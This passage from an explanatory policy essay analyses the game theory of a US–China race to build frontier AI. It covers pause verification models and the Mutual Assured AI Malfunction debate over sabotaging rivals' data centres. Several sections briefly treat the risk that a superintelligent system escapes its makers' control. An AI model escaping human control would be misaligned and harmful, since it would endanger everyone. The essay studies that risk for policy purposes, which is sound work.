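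One government could start alone by publishing the location and power supply of its largest data centres, keeping them away from military bases, and inviting its rival to do the same. The rival could check much of this by satellite. The first state would give up little if its rival ignored the gesture, although publishing the locations would give a potential saboteur a list of targets. The gesture would not cover military data centres, which Barnett doubts states would open to inspectors. A state with no secret AI programme would still have to convince its rival that it had none.

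## Would restraint on frontier AI pay for both sides, and for how long?

Even if two governments could see each other's data centres perfectly, they would keep to a limit only if each preferred it to a race. Some writers on AI think each state would race even if it knew its rival had stopped, while others think each would prefer to stop if it were sure the other would too. One side might also expect to win and see no reason to stop.

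### Three pictures of the race

The most common model of a race between states to build frontier AI is the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind this model but rejects it. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every kind of mental work. A government that wants to race usually assumes that AGI can be built soon and would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage. It also assumes that its own security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is already racing or soon will be. On these assumptions, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

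In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only rabbits on their own. Mutual restraint is stable without punishment, but so is a race, because neither state would want to stop alone. In Deadlock, a state prefers an open race to both sides stopping.

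*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online post by a philosophy teacher, derives these games from beliefs about risk and reward. Suppose that winning the race is worth W and losing it costs the same amount, and that each state has an even chance if both race. With probability q, the winner loses control of its system, and both states then suffer a loss of D. If neither builds anything, both get 0. A state whose rival holds back gains by racing only if

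(1 − q)W > qD

which is the same as q < W/(W + D).

If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the temptation to race disappears once q passes 10 per cent. If the harm and the benefit would be equal, q has to pass 50 per cent. The formula leaves out the harm of losing the race, because a state whose rival has really stopped cannot lose it.

Deadlock can arise when one state is the favourite. The table uses the same nine-to-one ratio and shows the position of a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning.

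| Chance that the winner loses control | What the favourite wants most | Would it prefer a mutual halt to an open race? | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6.25% | To race alone | No | Deadlock |
| 6.25% to 10% | To race alone | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 10% | A mutual halt | Yes | Trust dilemma |

The weaker state expects to lose a race, so it is never in Deadlock, the game in which a player prefers racing to a mutual halt. Two governments can therefore agree about the danger and still face different games. If both put the risk at 5 per cent, the weaker state would welcome a mutual halt that the favourite would refuse.

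The post argues that a deal to stop is feasible, given what AI executives say they believe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, for example, have put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. But company heads do not decide whether their countries race, and the 10 per cent threshold depends on the nine-to-one ratio. One reader replied that a leader who hopes AI will defeat ageing within his own lifetime may value AI much more highly than that ratio implies.

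### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that states face a trust dilemma even on the assumptions of people who want to race. The title refers to proposals for an American crash programme in AI like the one that built the atomic bomb. A congressional commission recommended such a programme in 2024. Its supporters assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that a race would be disastrous even for a state that seemed to be winning it.

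The most immediate danger is war. A nuclear power would see a system that could disarm it as a threat to its existence. It would have good reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the system was ready, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes that it hoped would not lead to a nuclear exchange. It would hold off only if it did not understand what was at stake, could not see the project, or expected to win the race itself. The first possibility contradicts the premises, and the second is unlikely because a project of that size would be very hard to hide. If the threatened state expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

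A state that avoided war might still lose control of the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that the assumptions behind a race to build such a system make it both more likely and more harmful. A system able to defeat every army would be just as dangerous to its makers if it escaped their control. The military advantage would also have to come from a sudden jump in ability, because gradual progress would let rivals keep up or intervene. A sudden jump would leave less time than gradual progress to learn how to control the system.

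If an American government raced to protect democracy and won, it might end democracy at home. The few people in charge of the AI system would gain the same advantage over their own country that the country had gained over others, which would make a coup much easier.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival is holding back, a state's expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better when p is above about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

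That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for holding back alone. If superintelligence is decisive, such a state would be at its rival's mercy and might well rate that outcome at −20. It would then need to be 72 per cent sure that its rival would hold back too. Katzke and Futerman could reply that war and loss of control would make an open race almost as bad as losing one. If a race were worth −18, the required confidence would fall to 20 per cent. So a government's willingness to rely on imperfect evidence depends more on the gap between the payoffs for falling behind and for racing than on the value of mutual restraint.

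Katzke and Futerman's own example shows how a sensible government could still choose to race. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. Stronger evidence that China had stopped could change this decision. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that such evidence would be available, because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary commercial AI. This is probably too hopeful, because leading companies now openly pursue such systems as part of their ordinary business.

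### The case for going faster

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks that a slow transition to AGI could be more dangerous than a fast one. Her argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND. She starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe. A state that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive will assume the worst. Kreps expects this uncertainty to be greatest in the years before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how far the others have got, so faster development would shorten the dangerous period. She compares those years with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

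She also expects AGI itself to reduce misunderstanding. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. If several governments ran compatible simulations, they might expect roughly the same consequences from the same move. That should help them recognise the same limits.

For this to work, progress would have to be both fast and visible. Kreps assumes that governments can observe test results, the scale of training and what companies disclose. She concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may put itself at a disadvantage. She also concedes that China might see secrecy as an advantage. These are serious problems for her argument because a faster race gives each side more reason to hide its progress. Her Cold War comparison also fits poorly. Much of the uncertainty then ended when satellites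 let each side count the other's missiles, which had little to do with how fast either was building them.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed is the main problem. He points out that under their safety policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may each relax their safeguards if competitors relax theirs. Outside experts now typically get days or weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months.

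The two writers also disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. Kreps places full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so she sees a long period of uncertainty that hurrying could shorten. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to the truth, there is little left to gain from hurrying.

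### A prize that ends the game

With Axelrod's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, steady restraint by both sides is worth 30 to each, and a breach that the rival answers with an open race is worth 14 to the side that commits it.

Suppose instead that a breach might win the contest outright, which is worth 100 and leaves the rival unable to respond. If the chance of winning is w, and a failed attempt leads to an open race as before, a breach is worth

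100w + 14(1 − w)

This is more than 30 when w is above 16/86, or about 19 per cent. If the prize were worth 1,000, a 2 per cent chance would be enough.

Patience hardly helps to preserve a limit here, though it normally does. A prize of 100 is equivalent to receiving 10 in every period for ever. More patient states would value both that income and the benefits of restraint more highly. The threshold would never rise above about 22 per cent, however patient they became.

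The risk of losing control matters much more because it reduces the value of winning. Let q again be the chance that the winner loses control. If losing control means a loss of 100, winning is worth 100 − 200q on average. If it means a loss of 900, winning is worth 100 − 1,000q. The table shows how likely a state must be to win for a breach to be worthwhile.

| Chance of losing control | Loss as large as the prize | Loss nine times as large |
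|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 19% |
| 5% | 21% | 44% |
| 10% | 24% | A breach never pays |
| 20% | 35% | A breach never pays |
| 30% | 62% | A breach never pays |
| 40% | A breach never pays | A breach never pays |

A side gains nothing from a breach once winning is worth less than the 30 that restraint brings. This happens at a risk of 35 per cent in the middle column and 7 per cent in the right-hand one.

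Each government will make this calculation with its own estimate of the risk. If one fears a 10 per cent chance of losing control and the other trusts its engineers completely, the top row of the table applies to the second. The state most likely to break the limit is therefore the one that worries least about the danger, and it would probably also develop the system less carefully.

### Why an honest pause gets harder to keep

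The chance of winning by surprise can also grow while both sides are keeping to the limit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how, using a model of a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and a follower. The two countries in the model agree to the pause openly and pay for monitoring. A tacit understanding would face the same problem with less information.

Gan takes much of the scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the leader has AI that can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. The follower is six months behind. Compute doubles every six months in both countries, but four times as much compute only doubles the pace of research.

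The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. Learning closes about a tenth of the gap each month, and at first it accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks, so the follower has less to learn and slows down. Gan gives a formula for a simplified version in which the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed. If u is the ratio of learning to own research when the leader stops, then

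catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

When learning provides four-fifths of the progress, u is 4 and the ratio is about 2, so the follower needs about 12 months to close a six-month lead.

Suppose both countries pause and keep their word. Neither country's AI improves, so the gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips. After two years the follower has 16 times as much compute as it had at the start, which would make its research four times as fast. If it starts cheating then, it can catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. The leader has to discover the breach and resume its own work within that time, even though its visible lead did not change during the pause.

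Monitoring has to make cheating a bad gamble. If it uncovers a continuing breach at an average rate of m findings a month, the chance of at least one finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan assigns each country 2.5 for a mutual pause, 3.2 for a breach that the other does not answer in time, and 1 for an open race. After a timely finding, the other country resumes development and both get 1. A country keeps to the pause if

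2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1 − e^(−mw)

This requires mw to be at least 0.383, which means a surprisingly low 32 per cent chance of detection. About two in three attempts to cheat would succeed, but a successful attempt gains only 0.7, while a failed one loses 1.5.

Monitoring that produces m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. The pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by this maximum gives 6.89 months, the shortest catch-up time at which the pause can work. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level after 18.9 months.

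| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

By month 24, monitoring could still deter a breach, but both countries would rather have an open race, worth 1, than keep paying for the monitoring.

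### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions of the 36-month pause one at a time.

| Change | Last month in which the pause can work |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to resume work | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to resume work | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
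| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |

After month 31.8, the pause would reach its scheduled end before a breach could succeed, so cheap monitoring would protect almost all of it. Pausing is much harder for evenly matched rivals, because a follower with as much compute as the leader does not depend on learning from the leader and can make up a six-month lead in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would at least let a pause between them begin.

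The dates deserve little weight. The payoffs are derived from the values placed on survival and strategic control, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides those values. The model assumes that every reported breach is real, so false alarms never start a race, and that monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets. It also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader. Yet in the same scenario, even if the follower cheated from the start and went undetected for 36 months, the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after resuming work. The follower would benefit from a breach only if it could use its temporary lead.

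The general point is more convincing than the dates. A limit on training or research that lets both sides keep buying chips makes a later breach quicker and therefore more tempting. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stop shrinking if the pause also stopped the growth of compute. This favours unwritten limits on chip factories or data centres over limits on what states do inside them, although states would have to give up more to limit the facilities themselves.

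For a pause to work in this model, a state must fear the race enough to want a pause but not so much that it would refuse to race in response to a breach. The payoffs assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in an open race, but the scenario implies 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, a leader that discovered a breach would keep waiting rather than join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the leader's threat to race believable, and the pause could work from then until month 10.4. If the risk of racing at full speed were only 25 per cent, the pause would be worth so little that it could hardly begin.

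Assuming the danger ends for everyone when the first country finishes its programme, a 12-month mutual pause with continued safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 per cent, and a 24-month pause cuts it to 7 per cent. But if the other country carries on with its own less careful programme, even a 24-month pause leaves the chance at 79 per cent.

### Could a leading state reassure its rivals?

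Much of the fear behind an AI race is fear of what the winner would do to the loser. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States might reduce that fear. They use "restraint" to mean a commitment by the United States rather than a mutual limit. The United States would keep building powerful AI but commit itself not to use a decisive advantage to destroy another country's independence, which they call "trampling". This would serve its own interests, because a frightened rival might attack before the United States gained that advantage.

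Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. A penalty that looks severe to a state today may mean little once it dominates the world, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Intentions also change, which is the type shift problem. Today's leaders may be sincere, but others will replace them, and overwhelming power may change even those who stay.

Governments often make promises believable by attaching costs to them. Patell and Guest consider four ways to do this.

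| Type of cost | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public vow to respect other states' sovereignty | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money for research on making AI obey rules | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding of that research | An aggressive state would pay it too |
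| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets in the hands of a third party | The assets may be worth less than domination |

Sunk costs work as a signal in many disputes because only a sincere state will accept them. They fail here because an aggressive state would accept them too. It has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack, since it plans to dominate everybody later. Tying hands could work in principle, but the penalty for breaking the commitment has to exceed the gain from domination. If a government valued domination at 100, a loss of reputation worth 20 would not stop it.

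The United States could take some measures soon. It could require AI developers to write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. It could also appoint officials with a record of restraint, give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes, and require the president to consult Congress before using force. Patell and Guest think none of these would be enough alone, but several together might be. Some could also backfire. For example, a new rule about weapons designed by AI might convince a rival that such weapons were coming.

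Patell and Guest also assess three more speculative mechanisms. The United States could place a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone, so an American first strike would have to hit the victim and the host at once. Engineers might also build "active shields", weapons that fire only in response to an attack or cannot operate inside a rival's borders. Finally, a first strike could automatically disable important American assets, much as United Nations sanctions on Iran could return automatically under the 2015 nuclear deal. Patell and Guest admit that all three are far outside normal policy and that it is not clear the United States should accept them.

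In theory, a state could remove the option of trampling by building only AI that can't or won't help with it. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that the known models had this property and that no secret ones existed. A model that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor that didn't refuse.

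The approach is weakest when rivals are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it against them. Patell and Guest think real governments will be much less sure. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that America is close to it, or that America would abuse it. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack, and it would need to last only until the rival caught up.

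Reassuring a state about the consequences of falling behind could also make a mutual limit easier to keep. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state that rates falling behind at −20 has to be 72 per cent sure that its rival is holding back before it holds back too. If it came to believe that falling behind would be no worse than Katzke and Futerman assume, it would need to be only 11 per cent sure. Patell and Guest leave it to later research to work out how two states could give each other such assurances. Washington would need one from Beijing too, since a state that leads when a limit begins may not lead after a breach.

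## Could the threat of sabotage hold an unwritten limit in place?

A government that distrusts its rival's promises can threaten to disable the rival's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that such threats could keep any state from bidding for dominance. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

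They propose it partly because they do not expect states to hold back voluntarily. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a pause would forbid, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. By contrast, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

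### How the threat is supposed to work

The argument starts with a state that tries to reach superintelligence before anyone else by having AI systems do AI research without people. If the state keeps control of the superintelligence, it may acquire weapons that leave its rivals defenceless, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project even if governments disagree about how controllable superintelligence would be.

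Rivals also have the means to interfere, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres, scarce chips and companies with weak security. A hostile state could start with spying, move on to covert interference or open cyberattacks, and as a last resort use physical force or threaten something unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that the leading state could protect itself in time. Building its largest data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could interfere during the work.

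If every government knows this, a state considering a bid for dominance should expect to lose its investment before it succeeds, and so it should not try. One frightened rival is enough to create that risk. States would only have to recognise the situation they were in, without negotiating. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter statement by the same three authors in TIME, gives an example in which Beijing has the lead and Washington must decide how to respond, the reverse of the roles American readers might expect.

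Two of the paper's historical precedents do not show that a state would sabotage a nuclear power's most valuable project. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, but Iran had no nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to be temporary. They hope it would push states to accept inspections, and that the states could later develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with an agreement on how to divide the benefits.

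### A forecast or a recommendation?

The paper claims both that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers and that governments should work to preserve it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, of the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates these claims into a forecast and a recommendation. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China makes the threats. The forecast is then that Chinese threats or attacks will prevent the United States from building superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that the two countries should advance slowly together, each still able to sabotage the other. Someone could believe the forecast and still think the arrangement too dangerous to encourage.

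If the forecast is right, the limit would be tacit. Neither government would have promised anything, and each would hold back because it had worked out what the other would do. But the limit would rest mainly on deterrence. MAIM comes closer to a tacit understanding in requiring each state to leave its own data centres exposed. That sacrifice makes sense only if the other state does the same, because a state that fortified its data centres while its rival's stayed exposed could race with little fear of sabotage.

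The recommendation would need talks, because states could hardly convey its details by conduct alone. Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings that neither side will fortify its data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. They also want each side to explain which kinds of interference it regards as minor and which as grave, so that neither mistakes a small attack for the start of a war. Finally, they want rivals to be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers. That would require inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies.

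Delaney breaks the forecast into three claims and gives his own estimate of each, assuming that the claims before it are true.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | about 70% |
| China then attacks, and delays American development by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

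Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 per cent. Raising each by ten points would give 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten points would give 15 per cent. The second claim counts only attacks that happen, but a threat that worked perfectly would never lead to one. Delaney recognises this possibility when he says that Washington's best strategy might be not to race visibly. The true chance that threats alone would slow the race could therefore be higher than his figure.

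### Unclear lines

The most common objection is that AI advances too gradually for any single step to clearly warrant an attack. Wildeford and Delaney make this objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and so does MIRI. AI research, for example, is already being automated gradually.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the line at fully automated research but add that deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives a similar example of Russian drones near NATO territory. Russia does not know exactly when NATO would shoot one down, and it is probably more cautious as a result.

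But vague threats work best when a state can easily stay well away from whatever might trigger them. A government gives up little by leaving another country's electricity grid alone. It can't keep a similar distance from automated AI research, because ordinary commercial work leads towards it. A cautious government would have to stop companies from doing profitable work that its rival might have tolerated, and a bold one would assume that the next small step was as safe as the last.

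Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that early, minor acts of sabotage would show a state that it had gone too far. But the original paper recommends covert methods partly because AI training is unpredictable, so a developer may mistake the damage for an ordinary software failure and receive no warning. The attacker could explain privately what it had done, but then it could no longer deny the attack.

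### Seeing too little, or too late

A state also has to know what its rival is doing, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a foreign government could judge how dangerous a new system was. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology, and that security at most AI companies is lax.

The two sides also disagree about timing. MIRI warns that a rival might have no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. They propose using inspections to enforce an earlier line if the process proves faster.

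*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, warns that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen, but say that any race to superintelligence carries the same danger and that MAIM would reduce it through inspections and regular contact. This is a reasonable defence of the recommendation, but it does not support the forecast, because a purely unwritten standoff would have no inspections.

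MIRI thought it circular to use threats to demand inspections when the threats themselves depended on inspections. It saw only one way around this, which was for a state to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI until its rival opened its laboratories. MIRI considered such coercion unprecedented and thought states would have good reason to resist it.

### Attacks by an unknown hand

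Wildeford and Delaney add that victims might not know who had attacked them, since advanced AI could imitate another country's hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this does not matter, because a state that expects its project to be sabotaged has reason not to start it, even if it could never identify the attacker.

They are right about the decision to start, but afterwards a state that can't identify its attacker doesn't know whom to negotiate with and may retaliate against the wrong country. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it has little hope of competing in AI. If Washington blamed Beijing for a Russian attack, MAIM would have caused a crisis between two countries that were both keeping to the limit. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, recalls the old problem of catalytic war, in which a third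 party sets two nuclear powers against each other. Secret sabotage would give a third party an easy way to do this.

### Delay without defeat

Sabotage might slow a project without stopping it. MIRI notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the usual example of success, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both programmes continued at a slower pace. The sample is small, and such games reflect their designers' assumptions.

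Strategists distinguish two ways to deter. Deterrence by denial convinces a state that its attempt will fail, and deterrence by punishment convinces it that the attempt will cost too much even if it succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state, a project costs 10, and sabotage stops the project with probability s. The attempt is worthwhile if

100(1 − s) − 10 > 0

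so sabotage has to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time to deter it. If dominance were worth 1,000, it would have to succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. A determined state can also try again. If sabotage stopped nine attempts in ten, seven attempts would still give the state a better than even chance of succeeding once.

If a state that was caught were also punished with a loss of 100, sabotage would need to succeed only 45 per cent of the time to deter it. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to depend on threats of wider harm, which are more likely to lead to war than threats against the project alone. It accepts that cautious leaders might give up sooner than this arithmetic implies, because a high chance of losing a huge investment can deter people even when the average return looks good.

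Rehman and colleagues argue that a state would lose its programme whether it obeyed the threat or defied it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage does not have to prevent superintelligence to be useful. A threat aimed at fully automated research could steer a state towards safer methods. Fortifying its data centres would leave a state with less to spend on research and would also reveal its intentions. These benefits are real, but they fall short of the paper's original claim that no power would dare to make the attempt.

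### Would the winner really dominate?

Rivals have a reason to attack only if they think superintelligence would put them at the winner's mercy. Wildeford and Delaney, who put China about six months behind the United States, give several reasons to doubt that it would. Capabilities may keep improving steadily, without a jump that leaves others far behind. A country that falls behind may be able to steal the leader's models. Nuclear forces may also survive anything an early superintelligence could do to them, since governments can isolate their command systems from outside networks. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the political scientist James Fearon similarly thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to disarm a nuclear power.

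A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently from MAIM's side, replies that the danger depends on how far one country is ahead of the other rather than on how advanced either is. If both expect the gap to stay small, neither has much reason to attack. But once AI does the research, a lead of a few months could grow into an enormous difference in ability. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments cannot base their security on the hope that this will not happen, especially when leading AI companies are planning for it.

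MAIM depends less on whether superintelligence would bring dominance than on whether leaders believe it would. Rendall and colleagues expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and those officials would see no reason to attack a data centre. Belief alone is not enough, because the same belief that would persuade Beijing to sabotage an American project would also persuade Washington that the project was worth great risks. As the expected advantage grows, the threat of sabotage becomes more credible, but states also become harder to deter from pursuing superintelligence.

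### From sabotage to war

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which deter attacks on their data centres as well as their cities. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might fear a nuclear war now more than possible American domination later. Rendall and colleagues likewise find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looked harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a government might do so again if it could plainly see its rival's AI improving out of control.

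A government could also raise the risk of war in small steps. In a Bloomberg Opinion column, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth recalls Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to burn them both, but either can behave in ways that make a fire more likely. MAIM's escalation ladder could work the same way. Each new act of sabotage would show that the attacker was serious and make it more likely that somebody would lose control of events.

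Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description better fits a state seeking total dominance, and that rivals threatening to sabotage it would be defending themselves. They expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But norms may change too late, since most governments now regard AI training as a legitimate business and missile strikes on data centres as an outrage.

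Mutual sabotage should be compared with the other likely courses of events, some of which are also dangerous. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both in a world of mutual sabotage and under an American national project that raced for superintelligence. They think mutual sabotage would carry a smaller risk of losing control of AI, because it would slow development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, mention carefully designed deterrence as a possible alternative. Mutual sabotage could therefore be better than an open race but still a poor substitute for an agreement.

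### What carries over from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. They think a standoff over AI lacks four of them, and they are unsure about the other three.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line | Everyone recognises a launch | Progress is gradual |
| Warning | Sensors detect incoming missiles | Rivals may overlook or misjudge a project |
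| Known attacker | The victim knows whom to strike | AI could disguise the source of an attack |
| Surviving means of reply | Some weapons would almost certainly survive | Nobody knows what an AI-assisted attack could disable |
| Effective reply | Retaliation would be devastating | Sabotage may fail |
| Control of the weapon | Warheads do not launch themselves | AI may escape its makers |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know all of the above | Governments do not yet widely accept the logic of MAIM |

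Hendrycks and Khoja object that this is the wrong test. Under MAD, a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it would stop a dangerous project before it was complete. It would therefore not need an arsenal that could survive an attack, or need to know who had attacked it. They compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Their correction is accurate, but it exposes a more serious difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. If a country with missile submarines sees an attack on its radar that may be a false alarm, it can hold its fire, because its submarines would survive a real attack and could still retaliate. A country that relies on sabotage may lose its chance to interfere once its rival has superintelligence, so the less it knows about the rival's progress, the earlier it has to act. Waiting could therefore be dangerous under MAIM. The Iranian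 example is not reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the American strikes of June 2025 did not lead to a stable standoff.

The analogy holds better for mutual vulnerability. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow limited their missile defences because a state that thought itself safe might be tempted to strike first. MAIM applies the same reasoning to fortified data centres. The paper also recommends building large data centres far from cities, as was done with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, notes that AI differs from nuclear weapons in being a general-purpose technology. Unlike a missile silo, the data centre that trains a dangerous model may also do work for banks and hospitals.

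Two of the RAND critics have since drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry better able to withstand attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Cold War stability depended on exposed cities and protected weapons, so both sides can claim the precedent. They differ over whether a frontier AI project is more like a city, whose exposure was stabilizing, or a missile, whose protection was. Protecting the project would remove a restraint on the leading state if exposure is what restrains it, but would reduce tension if exposure mainly tempts others to attack.

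### Governments and Chinese analysts

As of late 2026, it was unclear whether any government had adopted, rejected or acted on MAIM. President Trump has publicly talked about winning, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues) and insisting that the United States would stay ahead of China. His agreements with Beijing provide for talks and a channel for reporting incidents, but not for an agreed standoff based on sabotage.

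MIRI asked in April 2025 why no government was already using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, apart from export controls on chips. If MAIM were the default, one might expect some sign of it. The lack of public threats is only weak evidence against it, because governments would keep sabotage secret and might deliver warnings in private. MAIM's supporters can also argue that nobody has crossed the line yet, since people still supervise AI research. But companies are openly working towards superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that fear of sabotage already restrains them.

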